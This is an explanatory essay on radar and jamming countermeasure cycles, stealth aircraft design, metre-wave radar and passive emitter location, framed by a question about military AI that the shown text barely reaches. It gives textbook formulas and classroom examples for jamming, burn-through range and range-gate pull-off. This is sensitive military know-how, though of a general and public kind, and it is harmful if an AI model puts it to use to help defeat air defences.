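# Stealth, passive sensing and multistatic radar as ways out of the jamming contest, and whether military AI has equivalents

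## How radar and jamming answer each other

Radar finds distant objects with radio waves. A transmitter sends out a short pulse, part of it bounces off an aircraft or a ship, and a receiver picks up the echo. Armed forces began to field radars in the 1930s and to jam them during the Second World War, transmitting on the radar's frequencies to hide the echo in noise or create a false one. Radar designers changed their sets to resist jamming, jammer designers changed theirs in response, and the exchange has continued ever since. This kind of exchange is called a countermeasure cycle, in which each side defeats the other's latest device by adjusting equipment of the same kind.

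A few design changes each took away much of what the jamming contest had been about. Low-observable ("stealth") aircraft return very little echo, passive sensors transmit nothing, and multistatic radars keep their transmitters and receivers in separate places. Whether military machine perception has a comparable way out is an open question, and its defences keep failing against attackers who study them. Judging either case requires knowing how the ordinary contest works, starting with how little energy comes back to a radar.

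### The echo

Radar stands for radio detection and ranging. The US Air Force Academy's *Radio Detection And Ranging (RADAR) 1* teaches it to students as two jobs, telling whether anything is there and telling how far away it is. A radar measures distance by timing the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second) and have to go out and come back, so every microsecond between pulse and echo adds 150 metres to the range.

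Detection is harder, because the echo is so faint. The calculation in USAFA's *The Radar Range Equation*, a reading for the academy's course *Electromagnetic Warfare & Survivability* (2026), follows the power out and back. The transmitter radiates a power $P_t$, in watts. Its antenna concentrates that power in one direction by a factor $G_t$, the antenna's gain. At a distance $R$ the power has spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so the power crossing each square metre is

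$$\frac{P_t G_t}{4\pi R^2}.$$

The target catches some of this and scatters it. How much goes back depends on the target's radar cross-section, $\sigma$, which is the size, in square metres, of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. The scattered power spreads out in its turn, which brings in a second factor of $4\pi R^2$. Finally the receiving antenna, with gain $G_r$, collects the echo over an effective area of $G_r\lambda^2/4\pi$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Multiplying all this together gives the received power:

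$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G_t\,G_r\,\sigma\,\lambda^2}{64\,\pi^3 R^4}.$$

This is the radar equation. Because of the $R^4$ in the denominator, a target at twice the distance returns a sixteenth of the echo. The sample radar in the reading transmits a megawatt at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, through antennas with a gain of a thousand. From a target of one square metre at 100 kilometres, it receives about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ watts.

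Every receiver has a weakest echo that it can still pick out, $S_\text{min}$. Setting $P_r$ equal to it and solving for $R$ gives the maximum range:

$$R_\text{max} = \sqrt[4]{\frac{P_t\,G_t\,G_r\,\sigma\,\lambda^2}{64\,\pi^3 S_\text{min}}}.$$

The sample radar has a range of about 472 kilometres. Range increases only with the fourth root of transmitted power, so raising the power from one megawatt to four would add only 41 percent to the range, and doubling the range would take sixteen megawatts.

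### Why a jammer does best from far away

The crudest way to defeat such a receiver is to fill it with noise. A jammer carried by the target itself, a self-protection jammer, gets an advantage straight from the geometry: the radar's signal has to make the trip twice, the jammer's only once. If the jammer transmits a power $P_j$ through an antenna of gain $G_j$, the jamming power that reaches the radar's receiver is

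$$J = \frac{P_j\,G_j\,G_r\,\lambda^2}{(4\pi)^2 R^2}.$$

Divide this by the echo, $S$ (the $P_r$ of the radar equation), and the receiving antenna and the wavelength cancel. What remains is the jam-to-signal ratio, which USAFA's *Jammer / J/S Explorer* plots against range:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j\,G_j}{P_t\,G_t}\cdot\frac{4\pi R^2}{\sigma}.$$

The ratio of jamming to echo grows with the square of the range, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and the jamming only with the square. At long range, the noise therefore masks the echo. The jammer's advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches, and halving the distance cuts the ratio to a quarter.

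Somewhere on the way in, the echo becomes strong enough to show through the jamming. That distance is the burn-through range. The echo need not be stronger than the noise by then: USAFA's *Electromagnetic Attack* puts the tolerance of a modern pulse-Doppler radar, which sorts echoes by the target's speed, at roughly ten to one in the jammer's favour. Write $k$ for the highest ratio at which the radar still works, and the burn-through range is

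$$R_\text{bt} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,P_t\,G_t\,\sigma}{4\pi\,P_j\,G_j}}.$$

A further course reading, *Objective 3.10*, gives a worked example. An aircraft with a cross-section of 20 square metres carries a 100-watt jammer with an antenna gain of 5. It faces a ground radar with 3 kilowatts and a gain of 2,000, which can work with an echo at 4 percent of the jamming power, so $k$ is 25. Burn-through comes at 691 metres. At ten kilometres, the jamming is more than five thousand times as strong as the echo. These are classroom numbers and should not be used to predict a real engagement, but they show how strongly the geometry favours the jammer. With a thirtieth of the radar's transmitter power, the jammer hides the aircraft until it is less than a kilometre from the radar.

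Burn-through range also depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section. A smaller cross-section shortens the range, so stealth and jamming reinforce each other.

Stand-off jamming comes from a separate aircraft that stays outside the reach of the defences while others go in. This protects the jammer's crew but weakens the jamming. The jamming power reaching the radar hardly changes, while the echo from an approaching aircraft grows with the inverse fourth power of its distance. The jamming also has to enter through the radar's side lobes, the faint beams off to the sides of the antenna's main beam, where the receiver is much less sensitive.

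All of these formulas assume that the jammer's whole output falls within the band of frequencies the receiver is tuned to. Power outside that band does nothing, and the first few moves of the contest are about how much of the jammer's power falls inside it.

### One round of moves

A jammer can use its power efficiently by putting all of it on the radar's frequency, a technique called spot jamming. The radar can counter this with frequency hopping, changing frequency repeatedly so that the jammer is transmitting on a channel the radar has left.

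The jammer's designer can then spread the power across the whole band in which the radar might operate. The radar cannot escape this barrage jamming by hopping, but the noise is diluted. Covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in the channel the radar is using. With a tenth of $P_j$ in the burn-through formula, the range grows by the square root of ten, so the 691 metres of the classroom example become about 2.2 kilometres. As a compromise, the jammer can sweep a narrow spot of noise across the band, which keeps the full strength but hits any one channel only part of the time. Frequency hopping therefore does not defeat noise jamming, but the jammer needs much more power for the same effect.

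Noise jamming also gives away the jammer's direction, and more power makes this worse. Jammers therefore moved from hiding the echo to supplying a false one. USAFA's *Active Deception* describes early devices that received a pulse, waited a fixed time and replied, making a second target appear farther away. Their replies did not preserve the fine structure of the original pulse, so a reasonably good radar could tell they were false. Digital radio-frequency memory (DRFM) removed that flaw. A DRFM jammer samples and stores the incoming pulse, then sends back copies with a programmed delay, frequency shift and strength.

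The accuracy of the copy matters because radars pick weak echoes out of noise with a matched filter, which responds most strongly to the radar's own waveform. A good copy passes through that filter as well as a true echo does, so the jammer also benefits from the radar's noise processing. The jammer doesn't need much power either. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025) point out that a false target can be weaker than the real echo, as long as it exceeds the radar's detection threshold.

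Breaking a track the radar already holds takes more finesse. A tracking radar processes echoes only from a narrow window of range, the range gate, around the target's predicted position, and keeps the window centred on the strongest return. In range-gate pull-off, the jammer first sends its copy of the radar pulse with almost no added delay, so that it overlaps the true echo but is stronger, and the gate settles on the copy. The jammer then lengthens the delay step by step. Each extra microsecond moves the false echo another 150 metres out, and the gate follows. Once the gate is far enough from the true echo, the jammer switches off. This leaves the gate empty, and the radar has to search again while the aircraft gets away.

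The radar can counter this in its signal processing. The true echo always arrives first, because a repeater cannot return a pulse before receiving it. A tracker that follows the leading edge of the return and ignores any strong signal that follows therefore stays with the aircraft. Varying the waveform between pulses also helps, because a copy of the last pulse no longer matches the next one. The radar can also compare each track with its own history and discard those that don't behave like a real target.

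Jammers have since improved. The trade-journal article *Raven Whispers the Counter DRFM Gap* (JED, 2026) reports that DRFM jammers can defeat even wartime reserve modes, the settings that a military keeps off the air in peacetime so that no enemy can record them. The jammers can generate arbitrary waveforms and need no earlier recording. According to JED, every adversary close to the American level has such equipment. An electronic-warfare trade journal has some interest in sounding the alarm, and its claim concerns only waveforms kept secret until war starts. A radar might still protect itself by changing its pulses unpredictably during an engagement. But if JED is right, radar forces can no longer count on secret waveforms as a reserve.

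Throughout this exchange, both sides keep the same basic equipment: a transmitter, an antenna, and a receiver with some processing, all working in the same band. Frequency hopping needs a more flexible frequency source, barrage jamming needs a wider-band amplifier, and pull-off needs a memory. Leading-edge tracking uses a different rule for placing the gate. Some of these changes are difficult to engineer, but they modify the radar or jammer rather than replace it, so the side that falls behind usually recovers before long. According to USAFA, deception gains time and creates doubt but rarely breaks a track permanently. That is enough for many purposes. *With Waveforms and Wits*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes electronic warriors as mostly content to unbalance the enemy while the main operation, such as an attack on an airfield, goes through.

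### Phases of the contest

Clark and Gunzinger (2017) argue in *Winning the Airwaves* that the history is more than an endless exchange of this kind. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington, first published their study in December 2015. It divides a century of military use of the electromagnetic spectrum into three phases, based on how forces sensed and communicated and how their opponents interfered.

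In the first phase, which began in the First World War, armies transmitted by radio and their enemies listened. The listeners used direction-finding equipment to locate the transmitters, and could sometimes follow the messages too. Jamming was possible but seldom worthwhile. Early sets could not tune finely, so a jammer silenced its own side as well. Armies also moved at the pace of marching infantry, so overhearing an order was usually more useful than blocking it.

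Aircraft changed that. A bomber moved at several hundred knots, and by the time a direction-finding station had located its transmissions, fighters often could not reach it before it bombed or escaped. Radars and jammers had also become small enough to carry on aircraft. In this second phase, both sides transmitted and jammed. Britain set up fake beacons, code-named Aspirin, against the German navigation beams called Knickebein, and Germany jammed GEE, the British navigation system. British bombers also dropped chaff, strips of aluminised paper that appear on radar as thousands of false targets. Neither side used chaff until 1943 because each feared the other would quickly copy it.

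The cycle continued through the Cold War. The US Navy fitted its ships with jammers to counter Soviet anti-ship missiles. The Soviet Union built missiles that flew lower, and later built missiles that could home in on the jamming. The United States and Australia then developed Nulka, a decoy that a ship launches to lure missiles away.

According to Clark and Gunzinger, the second phase ended because suppressing air defences took up too many aircraft and losses were still too high. Towards the end of the Vietnam War, between half and three quarters of the aircraft in an American strike force were there to suppress air defences rather than to bomb targets. Even so, losses in the 1972 bombing of North Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of the same period reached 2 percent per strike. At that rate, a force loses about a quarter of its strike aircraft in fifteen missions. The third phase began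 when the Pentagon turned to stealth, along with passive sensors and lower-power radars, to get out of this contest.

Clark and Gunzinger say that improvements within a phase of the contest bring advantages that are "usually temporary", while more lasting ones come from combining new capabilities with new ways of operating. In *Winning the Invisible War*, Clark, McNamara and Walton (2019) complain that the Pentagon's main purchases of the time, a new airborne jammer and an upgrade of the Navy's shipboard one, updated existing programmes without changing how American forces fight. Historically, the opening for a new phase seems to come when a device becomes small or cheap enough to use, when combat speeds up until the old information arrives too late, or when the existing contest costs too much to continue.

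The scheme has weaknesses. Clark and Gunzinger wrote it to persuade the Pentagon to buy low-power systems, and the phases lead up to that recommendation. The phases also overlap. Listening to enemy radio was among the most useful measures of the Battle of the Atlantic, in the middle of the phase named for jamming. After the Cold War, when by their account the third phase had already begun, the United States stopped building B-2 stealth bombers at 21 aircraft and went back to improving its big radars and jammers.

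Clark's later evidence to Congress, *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies* (2021), repeats the three phases and warns against answering each Chinese or Russian advance with a new device. But it also credits the Allied victories over the U-boats and in the bombing of Germany partly to how quickly Britain and the United States introduced new radars, jammers and navigation aids. The Allies stayed in the cycle and moved through it faster than the Axis could. Clark replies that this is unlikely to work again, because adding one new sensor to a modern, tightly integrated ship or aircraft can take years. That objection concerns American procurement, so a side that can produce its replies faster and more cheaply than its opponent may not need a way out.

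### What counts as an exit

The CSBA phases cover whole militaries over decades. Judging a single change of design takes something narrower. Call a change an exit if the opponent's existing countermeasures lose most of their effect after it and a reply needs a different kind of equipment. Three questions test for this:

1. Does the opponent's existing equipment lose most of its effect?
2. Does a reply need a new kind of equipment?
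3. What does the contest turn on afterwards?

Frequency hopping passes on the first question, at least against a spot jammer, but fails on the second because the opponent can respond by jamming a wider band. The contest still depends on the amount of power in the right channel, so frequency hopping only continues the cycle.

Digital memory comes closer to passing, but narrowly fails the second question. It made much of the radar's resistance to noise useless, turned some of it to the jammer's advantage, and shifted the contest from raw power towards timing and waveforms. But radar designers responded with new processing rules and more variable pulses, in radars of the same kind.

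The arrival of fast bombers carrying radars and jammers is a better example of a way out. Direction-finding lost most of its value as a defence against them, and defenders needed radars and jammers that had hardly existed ten years before. The contest now depended on power and frequency rather than on who listened well. None of this held at sea, because ships and submarines mostly moved at ten knots or less and a bearing on a transmitter stayed useful for hours. A change can therefore be a way out against one kind of opponent and achieve very little against another.

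The word "most" makes the first question open to argument, and the right answer can change from one decade to the next. The third question is needed because the contest continues in another form after one side exits, and that form may favor the opponent. Clark and Gunzinger recommend passive and multistatic sensing to American forces, but they say it is easier for a defender at home, who can spread receivers across the country, connect them with landlines that are very hard to jam, and learn the local radio environment in advance.

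## How low-observable aircraft reduce the radar echo

An aircraft designer controls only one term in the radar equation, the cross-section $\sigma$. Almost all the other terms describe the radar, including its power, antennas, wavelength and receiver sensitivity. Detection range depends on the fourth root of $\sigma$, so modest reductions in cross-section shorten it very little. Cadirci (2009), in *RF Stealth (Or Low Observable) and Counter-RF Stealth Technologies*, calculates that going from 81 square metres to 5, which would take many design changes, only halves the range. Designers of low-observable aircraft therefore aim for reductions of a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Most of the reduction comes from the aircraft's shape, and the rest from hiding the engines and weapons and using materials that absorb radio waves.

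### Turning the echo away

Metal reflects radio waves as a mirror reflects light, as long as the surface is large compared with the wavelength. A flat plate of area $A$ that squarely faces a radar has a cross-section of

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi A^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, typical of radars that guide missiles, a flat plate of one square metre facing the radar has a cross-section of about 14,000 square metres. But the reflection leaves in a narrow beam, roughly $\lambda/w$ radians across for a plate of width $w$, or less than two degrees here. If the plate tilts by a few degrees, the beam misses the radar and hardly any energy reaches the receiver, even though the plate scatters as much as before.

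An ordinary aircraft nearly always has some surface facing the radar. Cadirci gives the example of one with a radar cross-section of 25 square metres from the front and 400 from the side. Upright tail fins are a particular problem where they meet a horizontal tailplane, because two surfaces at right angles can bounce a wave back towards its source even when neither faces the radar. Stealth aircraft therefore have slanted fins or none.

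Designers have used several kinds of shape. The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, is made largely of flat facets that scatter the energy in many directions away from the radar. The edges of the F-22 fighter's wings, tails, inlets and doors all line up with a few chosen directions. A radar in one of those directions gets a strong flash, but only while the aircraft holds that exact angle. The B-2 bomber has smooth surfaces with constantly changing curves.

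None of this helps if radar waves can enter the engine intakes and reflect off the compressor blades. The blades return a strong echo, and their rotation gives it a pattern that some radars use to tell friend from enemy. The F-117 has a fine wire mesh over its intakes, while the B-1B bomber has curved ducts that block the direct path to the blades. The B-2's intakes sit on top of the wing, hidden from radars on the ground. This placement suits a high-flying bomber better than a fighter, which radar may see from any direction.

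An ordinary canopy lets radar waves into the cockpit, where the seat, instruments and pilot's helmet reflect them. A thin film of gold or indium tin oxide makes the canopy conductive, so the waves reflect off its outer surface, which is shaped to direct them away from the radar. The aircraft carries its bombs and missiles inside the fuselage, and its echo rises whenever the bay doors open. Small faults matter when the echo is this low. Cadirci reports that engineers traced an unexpected increase in the echo of an F-117 prototype to a single loose screw.

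### Absorbing what remains

Before engineers understood shaping, they tried coating existing aircraft with radar-absorbing materials, with little or no success (Aronstein, 1996, *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*). By the late 1950s, designers had begun to realise that a very low radar cross-section had to be designed in from the start.

Some absorbers turn the radar wave's energy into heat through electrical or magnetic losses. Others make two reflections cancel. In a Salisbury screen, a thin resistive sheet stands a quarter of a wavelength in front of a metal surface. Part of the wave reflects from the sheet and the rest from the metal behind it. The second part travels half a wavelength farther, so its crests meet the troughs of the first.

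The screen works only near the wavelength for which the engineer set its spacing. With air in the gap, it must be 7.5 millimetres deep against a 3-centimetre radar and half a metre deep against a 2-metre radar. Absorbers that work by loss cover a wider band, but they get thicker and heavier as the band grows. Designers therefore use absorbers mainly where shape can't solve the problem, such as along edges and inside cavities. One expert Cadirci quotes ranks the priorities as "shape, shape, shape and materials".

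An aircraft could in principle also transmit a wave that cancels its own echo. The wave would have to match the echo's strength, frequency and direction while both the aircraft and the radar kept changing. Cadirci found no publicly declared system in service that does this.

### Calculating the echo in advance

To shape an aircraft this way, engineers must predict its echo before the aircraft is built. In the late 1950s, they began measuring models on outdoor radar ranges. Lockheed used such tests to help design the A-12, a spy plane for the CIA. This lowered the plane's cross-section, but not enough to avoid detection. Aronstein explains that the designers could test and modify, but had little theory for deciding what to try next.

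Maxwell's equations describe how radio waves scatter, but they have exact solutions only for a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an infinite wedge. Engineers needed an approximation for anything like an aircraft. A common approximation, physical optics, treats each small patch of the illuminated surface as part of an infinite flat sheet. It calculates the electric current that the radar wave would induce in that sheet, then adds up the radiation from all the patches.

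The physical optics approximation works well for flat panels but poorly near edges, where the current can only flow along the edge. On an ordinary aircraft this error may be unimportant, because mirror-like reflections are much stronger than the other echoes. Once the aircraft is shaped to direct those reflections away from the radar, the edges may be the largest remaining source of the echo.

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev supplied a correction. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, splits the surface current into two parts:

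$$\mathbf{j} = \mathbf{j}^0 + \mathbf{j}^1.$$

Here $\mathbf{j}^0$ is the current from physical optics and $\mathbf{j}^1$ is the additional current caused by edges, points and bends, which is usually significant only within about a wavelength of them. Ufimtsev accounted for $\mathbf{j}^1$ indirectly, using the infinite wedge, which physicists had solved exactly in the 1890s. The current close to a sharp edge is nearly the same as on such a wedge, so subtracting the physical-optics answer for the wedge from the exact one leaves the edge's contribution to the echo. An engineer can then add the contributions of the edges to those of the surfaces and, for more precision, include waves that travel from one edge to another.

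The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed's advanced-projects division, the Skunk Works, found the translation, according to a memoir by Ben Rich, who ran the division. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) reproduces the passage, in which Overholser explains that Lockheed could now calculate the echoes from a wing's surface and edge and combine them into an accurate total.

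Lockheed was not the only American organisation aware of Ufimtsev's work. Aronstein points out that some research centres already knew it and that Lockheed's rival Northrop cited it in its own reports. The American mathematician Joseph Keller had also developed a theory of edge diffraction in the 1950s, although it gives wrong answers in certain directions where Ufimtsev's does not. Lockheed's lead seems to have come from quickly turning Ufimtsev's theory into a design tool.

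That tool was a computer program called Echo 1. According to *Stealth*, a history by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, which led Lockheed's designers to a faceted aircraft instead of a smooth one. Physical optics and the wedge solution also work best on flat panels with straight edges. The F-117's faceted shape therefore came from the limits of the calculation, and later aircraft had curves once designers could predict the echoes from curved surfaces.

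DARPA started its stealth programme after a 1974 Pentagon study warned that networked Soviet air defences seriously threatened American aircraft. It asked five companies how small an aircraft's signature would have to be to escape detection at useful ranges, and whether they could build such an aircraft. McDonnell Douglas was the first to work out suitable thresholds but could not design an aircraft that met them. DARPA had not invited Lockheed because it did not know about the company's secret work on the A-12, but it later let Lockheed join under a one-dollar contract. Lockheed and Northrop then built models to be compared on a radar range. Lockheed won, and its test aircraft, Have Blue, flew in 1977. The F-117 followed and entered service in 1983. Northrop went on to build Tacit Blue, which helped lead to the B-2. DARPA calls Tacit Blue the first successful use of curved surfaces to reduce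 an aircraft's signature.

### What a thousandfold reduction changes

*Stealth Aircraft 101* (2017), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the B-2's radar cross-section at a thousandth of that of the B-52, a conventional bomber of comparable size. This ratio is only a rough guide, because governments keep the real values secret and they vary with angle.

Suppose a radar detects a conventional aircraft at 400 kilometres. The fourth root of 1,000 is about 5.6, so the same radar detects the stealthy one at 71 kilometres. The area it covers falls with the square of the range, by a factor of about 32. Burn-through range depends on the square root of the cross-section when the aircraft carries its own jammer, so it also falls about 32-fold. The classroom aircraft with a 100-watt jammer, whose echo showed through the noise at 691 metres, illustrates the effect:

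| | Conventional | Cross-section reduced 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range without jamming | 400 km | 71 km |
| Area covered by one radar | 503,000 km² | 15,900 km² |
| Warning before an aircraft at 900 km/h reaches the radar | 27 minutes | under 5 minutes |
| Burn-through range with a 100-watt jammer | 691 m | 22 m |
| Jammer power needed to keep burn-through at 691 m | 100 W | 0.1 W |

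Each tenfold reduction in an aircraft's radar cross-section cuts the detection range by 44 percent. The first takes it from 400 kilometres to 225, the second to 126 and the third to 71. The later reductions remove fewer kilometres but may matter more to the pilot, because they can open gaps in coverage between neighbouring radars. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Kill Chain & the EW Framework* describes stealth as shrinking the enemy's reach rather than making an aircraft invisible.

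Stealth helps most at high altitude. The horizon hides any aircraft flying at 300 metres from a ground-level radar until it is about 71 kilometres away, whatever its cross-section. Stealth lets an aircraft fly high, away from guns and small missiles, while giving the defender about as little warning as a low approach would.

Reducing an aircraft's radar cross-section cuts the required jammer power by more than it cuts the radar's range. The power needed to hide the aircraft at a given distance is proportional to its cross-section, so a thousandfold reduction cuts that power by 99.9 percent. A weaker jammer is lighter and harder for a missile to home in on. The power saving is the same for a stand-off jammer, whose noise reaches the radar at a steady strength, but the burn-through range is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section, so it shrinks only 5.6-fold.

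Stealth therefore reduces the amount of jamming an aircraft needs but does not replace it. A radar can still detect the example aircraft at 71 kilometres, and jamming can hide it for part of the remaining distance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999), F-117 crews in the 1991 Gulf War welcomed support from jamming aircraft after the first night.

### The effect of viewing angle

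A single figure for radar cross-section doesn't show how much the echo changes as an aircraft turns. *The Radar Game* tested this by comparing three aircraft in a simulated attack on a heavily defended capital city. One was conventional, one had a reduced echo only from the front, and one had a reduced echo from all sides, lowest at the front and rear.

At 500 feet, the defenders had valid missile shots at the conventional aircraft for 23 minutes and at the all-round stealth aircraft for seven. At 25,000 feet, the figures were 29 minutes and eight. The front-only design did little better than the conventional one, because it exposed its untreated sides and tail once it was among the missile batteries and again as it turned for home. It was detected less often on the way in, but more than 50 times over the target at low altitude, against about 10 for the all-round design.

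The simulation used simplified signatures and did not estimate how many missiles would hit, so the exact minutes mean little, but the comparison is still useful because an attacker deep inside a defended area has radars on every side. A front-only design makes more sense for a fighter defending its own territory, or for an aircraft that fires at a radar from the edge of its coverage and then leaves. Receivers placed away from the transmitter can also pick up energy that the aircraft's shape reflects away from the transmitter.

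Radar is also only one way to find an aircraft. *Stealth* (Kacena, 1995) lists heat, sound, smoke, condensation trails and visible light as signatures that designers have to control along with the radar echo.

### Why longer wavelengths weaken stealth

Most stealth designs work best against radars operating between about 1 and 12 gigahertz, at wavelengths of 30 to 2.5 centimetres. CSIS notes that these bands include the most common search and fire-control radars. Very high frequency (VHF) radars operate at 30 to 300 megahertz, with wavelengths of one to ten metres. Aronstein gives wavelengths of one to three metres for VHF early-warning radars.

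A flat panel stops reflecting radar like a mirror when the wavelength is longer than the panel. A one-metre panel reflects a 3-centimetre wave in a beam less than two degrees wide, but it scatters a 2-metre wave in almost every direction, so tilting the panel no longer keeps the energy away from the radar. Practical coatings are also far too thin to absorb much of the longer wave.

Resonance can then strengthen the echo. When a part of the aircraft is about half a wavelength long, or a small multiple of that, the currents along it reinforce one another, as they do in an antenna. Chaff uses the same effect, with strips cut to about half the radar's wavelength so that they return far more energy than expected for their size. Cadirci reproduces an analysis of the F-35 fighter against a radar at 150 megahertz, where the wavelength is two metres. The straight edges of the aircraft's wings and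 tail are one and a half to two wavelengths long, which is within the resonance region. The nose, inlets and nozzle have details smaller than a wavelength, so their shaping has little effect.

Resonance raises the radar echo at some frequencies and lowers it at others. A metal sphere returns nearly four times the echo its outline would suggest when its circumference equals the wavelength, but only about a quarter of the expected echo at a somewhat shorter wavelength. For whole aircraft, published work suggests that resonance makes detection easier. *Revisit of radar cross section enhancement for two types of radar systems* (2020) found that it increases the cross-section of a typical aircraft at VHF, and *VHF/UHF radar Part 1* (2002), based on German research, similarly concluded that metre-wave radar is useful against stealth.

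Better calculation cannot remove this weakness, because the aircraft's own dimensions cause the resonance. Ufimtsev's method assumes bodies that are large compared with the wavelength, but engineers have other methods for the resonance region. By 1985, they could apply these to objects about ten wavelengths across, or 20 metres at 150 megahertz, which is the size of a large fighter. Large tailless flying wings such as the B-2 are less affected because they have fewer small parts and no fins, but they need complex flight controls to stay stable.

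A serious weakness of VHF radars is their poor accuracy. An antenna of width $D$ operating at wavelength $\lambda$ produces a beam about $\lambda/D$ radians across. At a wavelength of 2 metres, an antenna 10 metres wide produces a beam 20 kilometres across at a distance of 100 kilometres. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the same antenna would produce a beam 300 metres across at that distance. A radar can compare signals within its beam to locate the target more precisely, but at VHF the estimate usually remains too coarse for a fire-control track, which must be accurate and updated often enough to guide a weapon.

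VHF radars are therefore mainly useful against stealth aircraft for cueing, which means pointing other sensors at the right patch of sky. A cued fire-control radar can concentrate on that patch instead of searching everywhere, but the benefit is limited. Ten times as much energy on the target extends the radar's range by at most 78 percent, from 71 kilometres to 126 in the example, and the radar still works in the band for which the designers shaped the aircraft.

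Cadirci adds that metre-wave radars detect low-flying aircraft poorly and share their frequencies with broadcasters and other users. Narrowing their beams requires very large antennas, which are slow to move and, at high power, vulnerable to missiles that home in on radar transmissions. Newer metre-wave radars are more accurate than those in use when the F-117 entered service.

### An exit or another countermeasure

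Some specialist literature treats stealth as one countermeasure among many. In evidence to Congress, Clark lists it with frequency hopping under electromagnetic protection. *Radar countermeasures*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, classes shaping and absorbers as passive countermeasures. Kacena, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter squadron commander, calls the development of stealth against radar-guided weapons an example of the "classic competition" between new technologies and their counters.

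These descriptions are right about the purpose of stealth. Like frequency hopping, it exists to defeat the other side's equipment, and it provokes a response. But whether it offers a way out of the jamming contest depends on how much of the opponent's existing equipment still works and what kind of response is possible.

A jammer can counter frequency hopping with about ten times the power, but a radar would need about a thousand times the power to recover its old range against the example aircraft. For a one-megawatt radar, that means a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power station. No adjustment to an ordinary microwave radar can provide that increase, so existing search and fire-control radars lose most of their effect against such aircraft.

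It is less clear whether the defender's reply needs a different kind of equipment. VHF radars are still radars, and some air forces already owned them. Stealth restored some value to the VHF band, which designers had largely abandoned for its poor accuracy. But a VHF radar alone cannot guide a missile to the target. The defender also needs other sensors to do that and a network to pass the track between them, which is a much larger change than retuning a set or adding a processing rule. On balance, an aircraft designed for all-round stealth is an exit from the contest with microwave radars, though a less complete one where the defender already has good metre-wave coverage.

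The objection is stronger against partial stealth. Adding absorbers and a few shape changes to an existing aircraft, as the United States did in developing the B-1B from the B-1A, is an ordinary move in the countermeasure cycle because it makes every radar somewhat less effective but leaves the defender's equipment useful.

Stealth is not a permanent way out of the jamming contest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* acknowledged that stealth's principles were by then widely understood. Copying the technology still took decades. By DARPA's account, China's first stealth aircraft entered service in 2018, 35 years after the F-117.

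Detecting a stealth aircraft depends less on transmitter power and more on wavelength, viewing angle and how well the defender combines several weak detections. It also depends on whether the aircraft transmits, because shaping and absorbers don't hide its own radar and radio signals. These signals travel only one way, so a distant receiver can pick them up.

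## Sensing without transmitting

A radar pulse is far stronger when it reaches the target than its echo is when it returns to the radar. With USAFA's sample radar and a one-square-metre target 100 kilometres away, a receiver at the target with an equally good antenna pointed at the radar would collect about 6 milliwatts, 126 billion times the power of the echo the radar receives. If the receiver had a much poorer antenna (a gain of 10) and the radar's main beam pointed elsewhere, so that only a side lobe with a gain of 1 reached the receiver, it would still collect more than a million times the power of that echo.

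Passive sensing takes advantage of this imbalance by detecting a target from energy that the target emits or reflects, without transmitting anything. Some passive sensors locate aircraft by their radar and radio signals. Others detect heat, which an aircraft can reduce but not eliminate.

### Locating a transmitter by arrival times

A single receiver with a directional antenna can measure only the direction a signal comes from. Several receivers at separate sites can locate the transmitter by comparing when the same pulse reaches each of them. Because the signal travels only one way, a one-microsecond difference in arrival time between two sites means the transmitter is 300 metres farther from the site the pulse reaches later.

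All the points that are 300 metres farther from one site than from the other lie on a hyperbola. If the transmitter is at $\mathbf{x}$, and the pulse reaches receivers at $\mathbf{r}_0$ and $\mathbf{r}_i$ at times $t_0$ and $t_i$, then

$$|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_i| - |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_0| = c\,(t_i - t_0),$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The moment of transmission drops out of the equation, so the receivers don't need to know it. A third receiver gives a second hyperbola, and the transmitter is where the two cross. A fourth receiver adds height.

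Suppose three receivers stand in a line, 30 kilometres apart, and each times a pulse to within ten nanoseconds, or three metres of travel. They can locate a transmitter 100 kilometres in front of the middle receiver to within about 7 metres from side to side and 90 metres in range. At 200 kilometres the range error grows to about 330 metres, because the hyperbolas cross at a shallower angle. That is accurate enough to send a missile with its own seeker towards the target. However, the track lasts only as long as the target keeps transmitting.

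The processor also has to match each pulse across the receivers. If two receivers are 30 kilometres apart, a pulse can reach one up to 100 microseconds before the other, and many fighter radars send pulses less than 100 microseconds apart. The processor then needs other clues, such as small irregularities in pulse timing, to decide which arrivals belong together.

Czechoslovakia specialised in this technique. Its army's first system, Kopáč, dates from 1963 and could track six targets. Ramona, which could track twenty, followed in 1979, and the truck-mounted Tamara in 1987. The Soviet Union developed a similar system, Kolchuga, which Ukraine later manufactured. The current Czech system is VERA-NG. Its maker, ERA, says it has one central and three side receiving stations, on masts of up to 25 metres, and covers frequencies from those of VHF radars upwards.

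Some claims about these systems need qualifying. Tamara, reputed to be the only system in the world that could detect stealth aircraft, could do so only when they transmitted, and the F-117 carried no radar. The horizon also limits range. A receiver on a 25-metre mast has a line of sight of about 430 kilometres to an aircraft at 10,000 metres. The 800-kilometre range sometimes quoted for Kolchuga would normally require a target more than 35 kilometres up, higher than any military aircraft in service flies.

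### What happens to the jammer

Because a passive receiver sends out no radar signal, a jammer has no frequency to find or pulse to copy, and a missile that homes in on radar transmissions has nothing to follow. ERA's sales page for VERA-NG lists a microwave link connecting each receiving station to the others, although ERA also claims there that the system emits no electromagnetic energy at all. Such links use narrow beams that are hard to detect from the side, and using cables instead would eliminate those emissions.

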